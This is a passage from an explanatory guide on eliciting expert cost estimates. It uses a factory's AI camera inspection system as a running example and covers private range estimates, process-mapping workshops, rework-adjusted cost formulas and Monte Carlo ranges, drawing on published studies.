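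The manufacturer can keep the supplier on the panel, record his interest beside his estimate, and ask a rival firm for its prices. If it excluded everyone with an interest, it would have nobody who knows camera prices.

### How the choice of experts changes the estimate

The pooled nuclear data show how much an estimate can depend on who gives it. Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini used 393 median estimates from 67 experts, most of whom had answered for several reactor types and levels of research spending. After adjusting for reactor type and research spending, they found that industry experts' estimates were 32% higher than academics', and public-sector experts' were 14% higher. Estimates from experts in the United States were 22% lower than those from Europeans.

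These percentages come from a model of the logarithm of cost. The researchers read its coefficients directly as percentages, which they acknowledge is an approximation. The exact conversions are 37%, 15% and 20%. Suppose academics estimate $4,000 per kilowatt and industry experts estimate $5,460. A panel of six academics and three industry experts would average about $4,490. A panel of three academics and six industry experts would average about $4,970, even though each group's estimates were the same.

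The researchers suggest that industry experts are more likely to think of rising labour and material costs, licensing and permits. If so, part of the gap between them and the academics arose because some academics' estimates covered fewer costs, and a list of what to include might have narrowed it. For the transatlantic gap, the researchers point to Europe's more recent experience of building reactors and of cost overruns.

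Because 55 of the 67 experts came from the two-stage nuclear study, the pooled result does not independently confirm the differences that study found. The differences also don't appear for every technology. In *The Effects of Expert Selection, Elicitation Design, and R&D Assumptions*, Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues (2015) pooled five studies with 65 experts on solar panels and found that neither employer nor nationality affected the central estimates. This may be because academics and industry experts had both seen many solar projects finished, while few people had recently seen a reactor built. If so, a mixed panel matters most for technologies with few finished projects, which are also the ones for which organisers are most likely to need a panel.

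The estimates varied more between individual experts than between types of employer. Research spending, reactor type, employer and region together accounted for about 23% of the variation in the nuclear estimates. Adding a separate term for each expert raised this to 62%. Balancing a panel by type of employer is sensible, but two equally balanced panels of six could still produce quite different averages.

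The way organisers collect the answers also matters. Across the 16 elicitations in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, ranges from in-person interviews were 33% wider than those collected online or by post, because the best cases were more optimistic while the worst cases were no worse.

An interviewer can ask follow-up questions and push an expert past a first reaction, which would explain the wider ranges. The researchers also suggest that experts who agree to a long interview may already take a broader view of uncertainty. The experts were not randomly assigned to interviews or online forms. The earlier nuclear paper found some sign of narrower ranges in person, though only 3% of its data came from interviews.

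Interviews widened the range only at the low-cost end, which is a drawback for a firm worried about overspending. Interviewers seem to have been good at getting experts to imagine breakthroughs. Someone interviewing the manufacturer's experts should spend at least as long on what could make the line more expensive.

### Taking a private estimate, step by step

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues developed a four-step question format that suits this stage, and many organisers also ask for written reasons. Here the machine-learning engineer gives her total for the inspection system.

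1. The lowest plausible value. The interviewer asks what would have to go right. She says that an existing model would have to work almost immediately, with images the plant already has, and writes $600,000.

2. The highest plausible value. She imagines scratches that show up only under special lighting and a part whose design changes twice in five years, and writes $2 million. The interviewer then asks her to suppose that the real cost turned out to be $2.6 million and to explain what happened. If the story sounds likely, she raises the figure.

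3. The best guess. She writes $1 million.

4. Confidence. She says how likely it is that the true cost lies between her two extremes, and writes 60%.

5. Reasons. She writes a few sentences about what is behind each figure, and marks the parts of the cost that she has never priced herself.

People choose different levels of confidence, so the organisers convert every range to the same level, usually 80%. Hemming and colleagues did this by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion:

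lower end = best guess − (best guess − lowest value) × (80 ÷ confidence)

upper end = best guess + (highest value − best guess) × (80 ÷ confidence)

The engineer's range extends $400,000 below her best estimate and $1 million above it. Multiplying both distances by 80 ÷ 60 gives a range from about $467,000 to $2.33 million. The rule is crude and can produce impossible values. If she had put her lowest value at $200,000 with 50% confidence, the lower end would be below zero. Hemming and colleagues cut off such values and showed participants their converted ranges, so that anyone who disagreed could change them.

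An 80% range doesn't necessarily run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The engineer might think there is a 5% chance that the cost will fall below her range and a 15% chance that it will exceed it. Her best guess may not be her median either. Many people give the most likely value, which is usually lower than the median when costs can overrun a long way. The organisers can check both points by asking her whether the cost is as likely to be above the range as below it, and whether it is as likely to be above her best guess as below it.

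The experts may also need practice with probabilities. Meyer and Booker warn that an expert can know the subject without knowing how to answer in the required form. The online questionnaire for the US nuclear experts began with short lessons on bias, overconfidence and percentiles, including an example of how badly experts had judged their uncertainty about the speed of light. It then asked for the 90th and 10th percentiles before the 50th, and told the experts to imagine scenarios in which the true value fell outside their range.

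Each expert should work alone and return the form only to the organisers. The covering note should include a cost figure only if the definition needs it. If the note mentioned the price of IBM's forecasting project, every expert's answer would probably shift towards that number. Meyer and Booker's rough guide is 30 minutes per question for an expert working alone who gives only an answer, and one or two hours if the expert also explains the reasoning.

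### How well the format curbs overconfidence

Organisers ask for the upper and lower bounds before the best guess because they expect the best guess to act as an anchor. An engineer who has just written $1 million may set the bounds too close to it. All five elicitation protocols that Soares and colleagues compare start with the bounds.

There is better evidence for asking about the lower and upper bounds separately than for asking about them in a particular order. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that people were slightly less overconfident when they gave the two bounds separately than when they gave a single range. According to Hu and Simmons (2023), Soll and Klayman suggested that separate questions make people search their knowledge twice.

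Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested whether it matters if people give their best guess before or after their range. They ran three online experiments with 550 members of the public in Canada and the United States. All the answers were percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. The order did not significantly affect the width of the ranges or how often they contained the true answer. After the ranges were converted to 80% confidence, they contained the true answer 62% to 67% of the time, depending on the experiment.

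Best guesses improved slightly when they came last, with the average error falling by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points from about 22. The pooled effect was small and positive, but only one of the nine separate comparisons was statistically significant. Organisers who want all three figures anyway may as well ask for the extremes first, since it takes no extra effort, but they shouldn't expect this to eliminate overconfidence.

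Letting people state their own confidence seems to help more. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies with 79 participants, mostly epidemiologists and ecologists. Two of the studies compared the four-step format with a three-step version that fixes the confidence level in advance. The four-step format reduced overconfidence more, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true difference could be anything from negligible to very large. Even with four steps, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth only 68% of the time. In the reef study, the figure for a typical participant's first answers was 69%.

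Organisers can also avoid asking experts for ranges they are almost certain contain the true value. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by David Budescu and Ning Du in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. *Health Opportunity Costs* used 80% ranges for a similar reason.

A reader of the private estimates can therefore treat one person's 80% range as closer to a two-thirds range. A simple correction is to widen both sides by about 18% (80 ÷ 68), which would change the engineer's range to roughly $370,000 to $2.57 million. The size of that correction is based on questions about diseases and marine animals. Engineers might be more overconfident when estimating the cost of a project they hope to work on, so the organisers should keep her original range beside the widened one.

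### What goes wrong without private estimates

Collecting estimates privately before the experts talk gives the organisers their best chance of finding out that people have misread a question. In the reef study, one participant estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey. After seeing the other estimates, he said he had made a mistake, apparently by confusing the figure with coral cover, and changed it to 0.6. The true value was 0.14. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity beforehand, but two of the 14 were still ambiguous, and the wide spread of private answers helped to reveal this.

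A group that agrees on a figure aloud may never discover that its members are counting different costs. For example, a factory panel could settle on $1.2 million while the supplier is thinking of equipment and the production engineer is including lost output. The first person to mention a number also anchors everyone else's estimates, and that person may well be the most senior or have something to sell.

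People may stand by their private estimates too firmly, as the nuclear experts perhaps did in Venice. In the reef study, the typical participant who stayed for the second round changed their best guess on three of the 13 questions. When people changed a best guess, they typically moved closer to the truth about two times in three, which suggests that more revision might have helped. The study had no group that discussed the questions without writing answers first, so it is unclear whether writing them down made people stubborn. Organisers can reduce the risk by calling the first figure a draft and keeping names off it.

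The written reasons are useful even before anyone sees the totals. Suppose the supplier doesn't mention retraining in its reasons, while the quality manager assumes that human inspectors will keep checking parts for a year after the cameras start operating. The organisers can raise both points at the first workshop without showing anyone's figure.

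## The first workshop: drawing a shared process diagram

At the first workshop, the manufacturer's four experts set aside their private totals and draw a shared diagram of the process. They leave prices until the second workshop so that nobody has a figure to defend while the group is still working out what it is pricing.

Ackermann, Andersen and colleagues (2010), in *ScriptsMap*, plan policy workshops as a chain of activities that typically last 20 to 50 minutes each. Every activity ends in a product, such as a list or a ranking, and the next activity starts from it. When two consecutive activities had no product between them, the planners knew they had left something out. The factory workshop could have a similar timetable.

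| Activity | Minutes | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree where the work starts and ends | 20 | Two cards, one at each end of a wall |
| Draw or list the steps alone | 30 | Four separate versions |
| Merge the versions | 50 | One diagram |
| Mark the loops | 30 | Arrows back, each with its cause |
| Mark who knows each step | 20 | Initials on the cards, and a list of gaps |
| Record disputes | 30 | A branch for each rival version |
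| Walk through a past project | 30 | Missing steps |

The workshop takes three and a half hours, not counting breaks. Mascaro, Wu and colleagues drew diagrams of COVID-19 with medical specialists. *Causal knowledge engineering*, their 2024 paper, suggests three to eight experts and two to four hours for a group session.

### From four drawings to one

The COVID-19 modellers usually began a diagram by fixing its first and last events. In their diagram of the disease in the lungs, these were the virus entering the upper throat and the failure of several organs. The specialists then worked inwards from both ends. They could suggest any cause or effect, but seeing both ends usually kept them from drifting into side issues.

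For the inspection system, the written definition sets the start and end points, but people may still disagree about steps just outside them. The supplier probably surveys a site before he quotes, which puts his survey before approval, and the production engineer may be counting the removal of the old inspection benches. The group settles each case and writes the answer on the card. Agreeing on when the system passes its acceptance test also helps, because that separates building the system from running it.

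The experts then work alone for half an hour. The closest published match to this procedure is in *Multi-method process maps* (Mackie, Ramella and colleagues, 2020), a study of a programme to screen young children for autism. Nine members of the programme's team first mapped the process individually, setting its boundaries, listing the actions in order, choosing a symbol for each one and adding arrows. Because time was short, one member then presented her map, and the evaluators asked the others whether it matched theirs and what they would change.

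Having one expert present is a quick way to merge nine maps, but it favors the presenter's version. With only four experts, everyone can present. The first puts one card on the wall for each step, and the others add cards or move them. Two experts may use the same word for different steps, which then need separate cards. For example, the machine-learning engineer uses "test" to mean running the model on images she has held back, while the production engineer uses it to mean sending real parts down the line.

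People can divide the same work in several correct ways, so the purpose of the diagram has to determine how fine the steps should be. For a cost estimate, it makes sense to split a step when different people know its two halves, or when one half may need repeating without the other. Mascaro and colleagues describe two checks that also work well for cost estimates. The first is to ask, for each arrow, whether something else has to happen between its two ends. The second is to look for boxes with many incoming arrows, since such a box often hides a poorly understood part of the process.

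Each arrow back to an earlier step needs a note on what sends the work back and which step it returns to. The second workshop covers the number of repeats. If the model misses scratches because its training images show too few of them, the engineer collects more images and trains it again. If it misses them because of glare, the supplier moves the lamps, and all the existing images may become useless. The COVID-19 modellers had to leave such arrows off their diagrams because they used Bayesian networks, in which arrows stand for probabilities and cannot form loops. A cost diagram can include these arrows, and repeated work can be a large part of the cost.

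Next, the experts initial every step they have carried out or supervised. If only one expert has initialled a step, its description depends on that person's memory. The organisers need to call someone about any step without initials before the second workshop. Mackie and colleagues drew their final map in "swim lanes", parallel bands that show who carries out each action. For a cost estimate, the bands also show whose time the project uses.

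Some disputes will remain. Mackie and colleagues advise drawing the competing versions into the map if the group can't agree, although their own group did agree. The COVID-19 modellers found wide disagreement about how the immune system responds to the virus, and kept several draft diagrams of the response. A majority vote would produce a simpler diagram, but the second workshop would then estimate costs for only one version.

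### What chip developers disagreed about

People who know a job well but have never had to describe it can struggle when left alone with a blank sheet for half an hour. Ford and Sterman (1997), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation to Improve Mental and Formal Models*, designed a sequence of small steps for this problem and tried it in a semiconductor company that was developing a custom chip.

Ford and Sterman were building a computer simulation of the project, and they needed to know how much of a later phase people can do before an earlier one is finished. Engineers can't build a prototype without a design, for example, but they may be able to write some of the test plans. Company records rarely contain such relationships. The researchers held seven workshops, each on a single relationship, that lasted 45 minutes on average. Two to five developers and managers attended each workshop, and the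 participants produced 23 descriptions in total. The participants had worked on chips for more than ten years on average.

The facilitator first worked through an example that everyone could picture, the steel frame of a ten-storey building. At the start, the crew can put up only the first floor, which is 10% of the work. Finishing that floor makes the second available, and so on to the top. Each expert then described the chip project in four ways, without talking to the others:

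1. A mental picture. The experts spent three to five minutes imagining the work as it flowed from one phase to the next, with their eyes closed if they liked.
2. A story. They wrote informal notes on what happens. One process engineer began with the fact that everything else has to wait for fabrication.
3. Anchor points. They wrote down pairs of percentages that they were sure of, such as how much design work is possible when a tenth of the specification is ready, with a reason for each pair.
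4. A graph. They plotted the anchor points and drew the line between them, and had to justify any sudden bend.

The group then displayed the graphs side by side. Each expert told the story behind their own, and the facilitator asked what in people's roles might explain the differences. The experts didn't have to agree, but sometimes they did. For example, three experts discussed the design phase, which consisted of 17 blocks of code. All three knew that the team had to write a few blocks, about 20% of the code, before it could start most of the others. After comparing their graphs, they decided that the line should stay flat at the beginning to show this, and the group produced a better graph.

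Working in small steps also helped participants find errors. One engineer's first graph implied that the team could finish more work than was available to it, and the engineer corrected the line after examining it with the group. Only one participant got stuck. The facilitator got the anchor points by asking that person to break the phase into chunks by when each became available, then name the chunks, estimate their sizes and link them.

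The widest disagreement was about how early design could begin. The four participants in that workshop were a marketer and a product architect, who define what the chip should do, and a designer and a design manager, who turn the definition into code. The marketer thought the designers could usefully do most of their work after seeing only a little of the definition. The designer and the design manager thought they needed roughly half of it before doing any significant work. Through most of the design phase, the marketer's and designer's estimates of how much work was available to do differed by more than 50% of the total design work.

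Two worksheets from this workshop record experts' estimates of how much design work could be done with an incomplete definition. The architect wrote that designers could do 40% of their work with 10% of the definition, and 85% with 60% of it. Another participant thought they could do only 20% of their work with 10% of the definition, and 50% with 70% of it.

Marketers believe that design can start while the product is still vague, but designers believe that they need detailed and stable specifications. The vigorous discussion helped both groups understand their earlier conflicts. A cost estimate from either person alone would have contained one of these beliefs without anyone noticing. With the marketer's graph, the two phases overlap and the project is short. If the designer is right, a firm that plans for that overlap will pay designers to wait or redo work. Ford and Sterman used such differences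 to decide how far to vary each relationship when they tested the simulation, rather than averaging the two graphs into a schedule that nobody in the room believed.

The evidence for the method is thin. Ford and Sterman designed, applied and evaluated it themselves, with no comparison group using another method. They don't report whether the marketer or the designer turned out to be right. Their claim that private descriptions reduce groupthink is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They do show that experienced colleagues on one project can hold incompatible views of it, and that 45 minutes can be enough to reveal this.

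The sequence needs only one change for a process diagram. The machine-learning engineer can picture the last system she worked on, write an account of it, and list the steps she is sure of with a reason for their order before she draws anything.

### A draft or a blank sheet

The organisers could also draw most of the diagram themselves using the experts' written reasons and a visit to the line. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* describes a project that worked this way without a workshop.

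Engineers on this 2025 project interviewed three emergency medicine specialists one at a time, drafted a model themselves, and then asked the specialists to look for gaps and challenge its assumptions.

At first, the COVID-19 modellers also favoured starting from a draft. Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, explain that a template gave the specialists something to criticise and so sped up the discussion. Their 2024 paper describes problems in the earliest workshops. The first drafts came largely from the team's older model of pneumonia, but the specialists thought COVID-19 acted quite differently on the body. In some sessions they removed almost everything except the draft's start and end points. The modellers also prepared a timeline of the immune response and checked it with one expert, but the group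 found it unworkable and the modellers soon dropped it. For later diagrams of the immune system, they started with an almost empty sheet.

Those drafts clearly didn't anchor the doctors. A draft of the inspection system might be more dangerous because it would look right. If the organisers based it on a supplier's brochure, the experts might reword every box without noticing a missing step. When a group makes only a few changes to a draft, the organisers can't tell whether the draft was good or the group was lazy. None of these studies gave one group a draft and a similar group a blank sheet, then compared both diagrams with a finished project.

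*On 'self-facilitating' templates for technology and innovation strategy workshops* (Phaal, Kerr and colleagues, 2016) compares two kinds of wall chart used at a Swedish company. Twenty-one employees worked in six small groups on three business opportunities, with two groups on each. One group in each pair filled in a plain chart, and the other filled in a chart with numbered stages and prompts in pale grey. On a five-point scale, people rated the chart with prompts higher for completeness (3.6 against 2.7) and ease of use (4.2 against 3.1). The groups using it also wrote down 18 lessons, compared with ten from the other groups.

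These are opinions about the charts, and nobody checked the plans. Everyone knew the purpose was to compare an old chart with a new one, and the groups with the new chart received extra instructions. Some participants worried that prompts would narrow their thinking. Still, a prompt such as "What has to stop while you do this?" doesn't name a step, so it should anchor people less than a finished draft would. Participants unanimously found it useful to have two groups work on the same topic, because the two groups in each pair produced different insights. This modestly supports using parallel panels.

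The accuracy of a draft diagram depends on who checks it. In *Towards a Method for Modelling Socio-technical Process Transformation in Digital Agriculture*, Mannari, Bacco and colleagues visited Tuscan cheese producers who were introducing a farm management system, drew diagrams of the work before and after the change, and showed them to three discussion groups. The groups found missing tasks and a missing link between the software agency, the agronomist and the vet. The first two groups contained only researchers, who couldn't correct the details of the daily work. The third group included the agronomist and the vet who advise the farms, and it provided accurate information about the activities and how often they happen. Both advisers struggled with the symbol for a decision, and the vet ignored the small icons inside the boxes, so plain boxes, arrows and words are enough for a factory diagram.

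The best compromise is for the organisers to draft a diagram beforehand but not show it to the experts. The wall starts with the two end cards and a few printed questions. Once the experts have merged their own versions, the organisers compare the result with the draft and ask about any step that appears only in the draft. This takes longer than having the experts correct a draft from the start. If the experts can spare only an hour, Mascaro and colleagues suggest revealing a draft one piece at a time, so that people comment on each part before they see the whole.

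### Group sessions, single interviews and video calls

The COVID-19 project is one of the few to report how much expert time each kind of meeting took. Its 35 experts gave a total of 126 hours. Seven group workshops took 106 hours, or about 15 expert-hours each, and 15 one-to-one meetings took the other 20. The first session on each diagram was usually a two-hour workshop with seven to 12 specialists, because no one person understood every part of the disease.

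Mascaro and colleagues found the later one-to-one meetings better for settling persistent disagreements, and these meetings removed the pressure to agree out of politeness. Eleven of the 15 meetings reviewed a diagram from a workshop, and in ten of those the reviewer had not helped to draw it. If such a reviewer accepts the diagram, that suggests the result didn't depend on who attended the workshop. It is weaker evidence that the diagram is correct, because the specialists were reading the same literature and many had little direct experience of treating the disease.

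Before the early workshops, the team sent out about 100 questions. This worked badly because many doctors felt that the answers depended on details the questions left out, so the team later sent background material instead. In *Bridging the gaps in test interpretation of SARS-CoV-2 through Bayesian network modelling*, a related project on virus testing, the modellers held a workshop, refined the diagram in one-to-one discussions, and held a second workshop to check it. The manufacturer can do the same by calling each expert for half an hour between its two workshops.

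Lockdowns forced all these meetings online, and the team came to prefer meeting that way. Video calls were cheaper, reached experts across a wide area and allowed shorter, more frequent sessions. The facilitator could control what everyone was looking at, and the experts had their own papers to hand. Mascaro and colleagues concede that people exchange ideas more freely in person, especially during breaks. They ran no in-person sessions for comparison, and the pandemic had made experts unusually willing to help. Unlike the doctors, the manufacturer's experts have a reason to meet in person, because they can walk over to the line and see how much room there is above the belt. The calls between workshops can be online.

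### The inspection system's diagram

Suppose each of the four experts has drawn a version of the process. The machine-learning engineer lists collecting images, labeling them, training, testing, deploying and retraining. The supplier's version starts with the lamps and ends when he hands over the equipment. The production engineer's is mostly about stopping and restarting the line, and the quality manager's is about deciding which scratches matter. Merging the four versions gives five steps.

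| Step | What happens | Who knows it | What sends work back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specify the task | Agree which scratches count and how to prove that the system catches 98 of every 100 bad parts | Quality manager | Inspectors judge the same part differently, so the manager rewrites the rules |
| Collect and label images | Photograph good and bad parts; inspectors mark the scratches | Quality manager, machine-learning engineer | A rare scratch has too few examples |
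| Train and test | Fit the model and try it on images it has not seen | Machine-learning engineer | The model misses scratches, so she needs more images or better lighting |
| Install and connect | Stop the line, mount cameras and lamps, link them to the line's controls and to the arm that removes bad parts, run trials | Production engineer, supplier | Vibration or glare spoils the pictures, so the team collects new ones |
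| Monitor and retrain | Check samples by hand and update the model | Quality manager, machine-learning engineer | A part changes shape, so the task needs a new specification |

A software engineer working alone would leave out the "install and connect" step. The machine-learning engineer's version just says "deploy", because in most of her projects that means copying a model to a server. It omits the mountings, the lost production and the arm that pushes bad parts off the belt.

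The merged diagram also shows a problem that none of the four lists contained. The second step needs images, but the cameras don't arrive until the fourth. The supplier proposes a temporary camera and lamp over the belt. The machine-learning engineer wants pictures from the final cameras, since a model trained under one set of lamps may fail under another. The group draws both options as branches. With the temporary camera, the work may have to go back from installation to image collection, while with the final cameras, the plant buys equipment before it knows whether the model will work.

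### When to stop, and what the diagram leaves out

*A user needs assessment to inform health information exchange design and implementation* describes a usable stopping rule. Researchers charted how hospital staff request and collect information, then checked the chart in interviews with doctors until they reached saturation, when further interviews add nothing new. The factory's diagram is ready when two people who didn't draw it, such as a former customer of the supplier and a maintenance technician, can each follow a past project through it from start to end without finding a missing step. Every step should also have either initials or the name of someone to call. Unresolved branches needn't delay the second workshop.

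Many researchers don't validate their process maps. According to *Process mapping in clinical healthcare settings in low-income and lower-middle-income countries*, researchers asked local health workers to validate the final map in only six of 26 studies. *Is it possible to automate the discovery of process maps* reviews 70 studies that used maps to work out the cost of care, and in most of them the researchers never validated the map.

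Familiar processes take less effort to map and estimate. In *Cost of physiotherapy non-attendance at a metropolitan hospital in Australia*, three staff members mapped what happens when a patient misses an appointment and estimated the time for each step in two video discussions. The researchers then checked the results by email with 15 colleagues. One session can cover both mapping and estimating when staff deal with the process routinely, but the manufacturer's experts have never seen their system running.

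Even a carefully checked diagram describes what the experts who drew it expect people to do. After the planners of the autism screening programme had agreed on their map, Mackie and colleagues interviewed 52 screening staff. The staff had been changing the procedure depending on whether they or the parents were worried, whether the parents seemed ready to discuss autism, and what else the family needed. These changes could affect how soon a child received a diagnosis. On the factory line, the night shift might switch the system off if it rejects too many good parts, and none of the four experts would think to include that in the diagram.

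Watching people work can uncover such habits. For *Defining workload components and activity standards for human resources professionals*, observers spent about 200 hours following office staff in Iranian public hospitals, partly because people misremember their own work in interviews. The planned system has no operators to watch yet, but the production engineer can spend a night shift with the current inspectors. If the supplier has a customer who allows visits, the engineer can also ask the operators there what they do when the cameras make a mistake.

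## The second workshop: turning the diagram into one cost model

In the second workshop, the manufacturer's experts use the diagram from the first workshop, which shows five steps, arrows for repeated work and two branches for the cameras. They write a cost term for each step and add the terms up.

### A cost for every box

A typical term looks like this:

cost of a step = expected passes × (hours × hourly cost + materials) + share of equipment

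An hour of a person's work costs more than their hourly wage. *FLARE* (Idoko, Paudel and colleagues, 2026), a method for costing AI in hospitals, uses a rule from time-driven activity-based costing, an accounting method. The rule divides a person's annual cost by the hours left after meetings, sick leave and breaks. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year and has 1,500 such hours costs $100 an hour, compared with $72 if the same cost is divided by all 2,080 hours on the payroll.

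*Mathematical Formulation*, a general cost formula from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (a US energy laboratory), divides equipment's price by its lifetime and yearly output. A $20,000 server that lasts five years and serves four lines equally would add $5,000 to this line's cost over that time.

The expected passes come from the arrows. Let r be the chance that a step has to be repeated. The team always does the step once, does it a second time with probability r, a third time with probability r², and so on. The average number of passes is therefore

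1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1−r)

If half of all training runs fail the test, r is 0.5 and the team trains the model twice on average. The experts settle on these figures for the build:

| Step | Hours per pass | Chance of a repeat (r) | Expected passes | Expected hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specify the task | 200 | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| Collect and label images | 600 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 800 |
| Train and test | 400 | 0.5 | 2 | 800 |
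| Install and connect | 900 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1,000 |
| Whole build | 2,100 | | | 2,800 |

At $100 an hour, 2,800 hours cost $280,000. Monitoring and retraining take 300 hours a year, which comes to $150,000 over five years. The group enters all equipment and computing as a single $70,000 item. The total is $500,000, without discounting, because under the written definition, later years count at full value. If the production line runs 4,000 hours a year at 1,200 parts an hour, the cost is about two cents a part.

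An estimator who counted each step once would get $210,000 for the build, a quarter too low. In *Guidance for AI Software Development*, a talk from a vendor of estimating software, Minkiewicz (2025) argues that standard software costing falls short for AI because the work is iterative and experimental. The problem predates AI. The US government cancelled the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, a fusion device, after its cost rose far above early estimates that outsiders had checked. Later reviews found that those estimates had severely understated the difficulty of making the new parts and the amount of rework.

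Putting labour in every box also lets the model include the extra engineering time needed to meet a stricter accuracy target. Li and colleagues treated engineering as a fixed cost, so in their formula a stricter target requires more data and computing but no more engineers' time. In the factory's formula, raising the target from 98 to 99 bad parts caught in every 100 would make a failed test more likely. If r for training rose from 0.5 to 0.6 as a result, the expected passes would rise from 2 to 2.5, and the build would cost another $20,000.

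### Where the arrows land

The formula 1/(1−r) is exact only if every pass takes the same hours and has the same chance of failing. Repeat passes are often shorter in practice because the engineer has already written the training code. Some failures also make the next one more likely, because the team has already tried the easy fixes.

The table contains a bigger simplification. It treats a failed test as another 400 hours of training, but on the diagram the arrow from "train and test" can also lead back to image collection. Suppose every failure sends the team back there, with the same hours and chances as before. Each round then takes 800 expected hours for images and 400 for training, and the team needs two rounds on average. The total is 2,400 hours instead of the table's 1,600, which adds $80,000 to the build.

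The experts could decide that half the failures need new images, which would add $40,000. They can also keep two versions of the formula, as they did with the temporary and final cameras on the diagram. If they still dispute an input, they can record each expert's figure in the model until the organisers combine the figures.

### Agreeing on the formula before the figures

The experts should accept the formula before anyone enters figures. The machine-learning engineer may want the project to go ahead. If she knows that the term for repeated training adds $40,000, she has a reason to argue for leaving it out. Without figures, she only has to say whether training sometimes has to be repeated, and she knows that it does.

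For each term on the wall, the facilitator can ask for its unit and who will supply its value. Asking for units catches many mistakes, because an entry such as "Labelling, 600" could mean hours, images or dollars. The facilitator can also ask each expert to describe a change in the plant that would alter the cost without altering any term. If the production engineer says a stoppage would, the formula lacks a term for lost production.

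No published study seems to have taken one group of human experts through both workshops to cost a technology. The nearest example is *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), in which an AI model simulates all the experts. Earlier simulated workshops lead to the choice of one future pathway, and a later one turns it into inputs for energy models. As in paired workshops, three simulated experts confirm the scope and agree on a list of variables and their units before the system produces a table of values. But a single model generates all three experts' contributions, so their agreement is poor evidence that three real engineers would accept the structure. Organisers could still use a simulated panel as a cheap rehearsal to see which terms might come up.

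*A Costing Framework for Fusion Power Plants* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a real case, work done from 2017 to 2024 for ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy research. The first version of the framework took its cost formulas from older design studies and covered only construction costs. The engineering company Bechtel compared the results for the conventional parts of the plant with its own figures and found rough agreement.

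In 2019, the project used work by the consultancy Lucid Catalyst to add indirect costs such as engineering and construction management. For many designs, most of the cost turned out to be outside the fusion core. From 2022, specialists from Princeton's plasma laboratory improved the treatment of tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen that many designs burn. The formula changed as people with different experience joined, which is the argument for having the production engineer and the supplier in the same workshop.

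In 2023 the fusion researchers took their main headings from a numbered list of accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency had proposed for nuclear plants in 2001 and other nuclear organizations had since adopted. Account 10 covers work before construction, account 20 covers construction, and accounts 30 to 60 cover indirect and other capital costs. Using an existing list meant they didn't have to negotiate the headings, and it makes designs comparable. Because the list was made for fission plants, the researchers had to fit in fusion's own equipment, such as remote handling.

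A working group organised by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental organisation, built on this list. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group kept the accounts fixed and treated one of them, 22.1.3, as a slot for whatever drives the fusion reaction. The slot holds magnets in designs that confine the fuel magnetically, lasers in designs that compress a fuel target with light, and banks of capacitors that release large pulses of electricity in hybrid designs. Supporters of rival machines can therefore share one formula for the turbines and buildings and argue about a single account. The factory's experts could handle the camera branches the same way, with one formula and a slot for the step that differs.

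The capacitors also show how an engineering choice becomes a term in a model. They wear out with use, so an operator can either replace them on a schedule or buy more at the start and run them at a lower voltage so that they last as long as the plant. The group discussed this on its weekly calls and put both options into the model, the first with a recurring cost and the second with a higher initial cost.

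Participants reached agreement through quarterly meetings, weekly calls and shared code that they could run themselves. Five of the 15 contributors named in the paper worked for Woodruff Scientific, the company that wrote the code. The published chronology lists talks, demonstrations and drafts, but no private estimates or votes. It is good evidence that people from different camps can work with one cost structure, but it doesn't show how far apart their own cost estimates were or whether the discussions brought them closer.

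The detailed cycle on pulsed power took 16 weeks, from November 2024 to March 2025, and the group's support ended as the cycle on magnets was due to start. Two workshops can't cover that much detail, so the factory's experts should spend their time on the few terms that make up most of the cost.

### From single figures to a range

Once the formula is fixed, each expert gives a range for the inputs of the steps they initialled, answering the same questions as for the private totals. For repeats, asking about past projects is easier than asking about chances. If the machine-learning engineer remembers eight projects that took 16 rounds of training in total, the average is two passes per project, so r is 0.5.

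She may not be sure of that 0.5, and her uncertainty raises the expected cost. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, depending on how shiny the part is. The expected passes are then 1.33 or 4, which average 2.67. Using r = 0.5 in the formula gives only 2. The difference is 267 hours, or about $27,000.

The organisers then need a range for the total cost. Adding up all the low values and then all the high ones is easy, but the resulting extremes can be very unlikely. Idoko and colleagues use this method in a case study of an AI system that looks for blocked arteries in the brain scans of stroke patients. They estimate that the usual treatment pathway costs 12,099 Canadian dollars a patient, with a range of 11,491 to 13,011. The low figure requires every activity to take its minimum time. If ten unrelated activities each have a one in ten chance of doing so, the chance that all ten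 do is one in ten billion.

A simulation avoids this. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, guidance from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the usual version, called Monte Carlo. The computer picks a random value from each cost element's range, adds the values to get one possible total, and repeats this many times. The organisers can then read the percentiles off the list of totals.

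In the factory example, repeats alone produce a wide range of costs, even if everyone is certain of the hours, the hourly cost and the chances of a repeat. About one project in three has no repeats and costs $210,000 to build. Half of all projects cost $250,000 or less, and about one in ten costs more than $380,000. A few projects repeat steps many times, which raises the average to $280,000. A firm that budgets for the average has about a 40% chance of overspending.

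### Inputs that rise together

That calculation treats the repeats as unrelated, which is probably wrong. If glare is the problem, the images, the training and the installation may all need redoing. All three steps would need a repeat in about one project in 80 if the repeats were unrelated, but it could be as many as one in ten if glare causes most of them.

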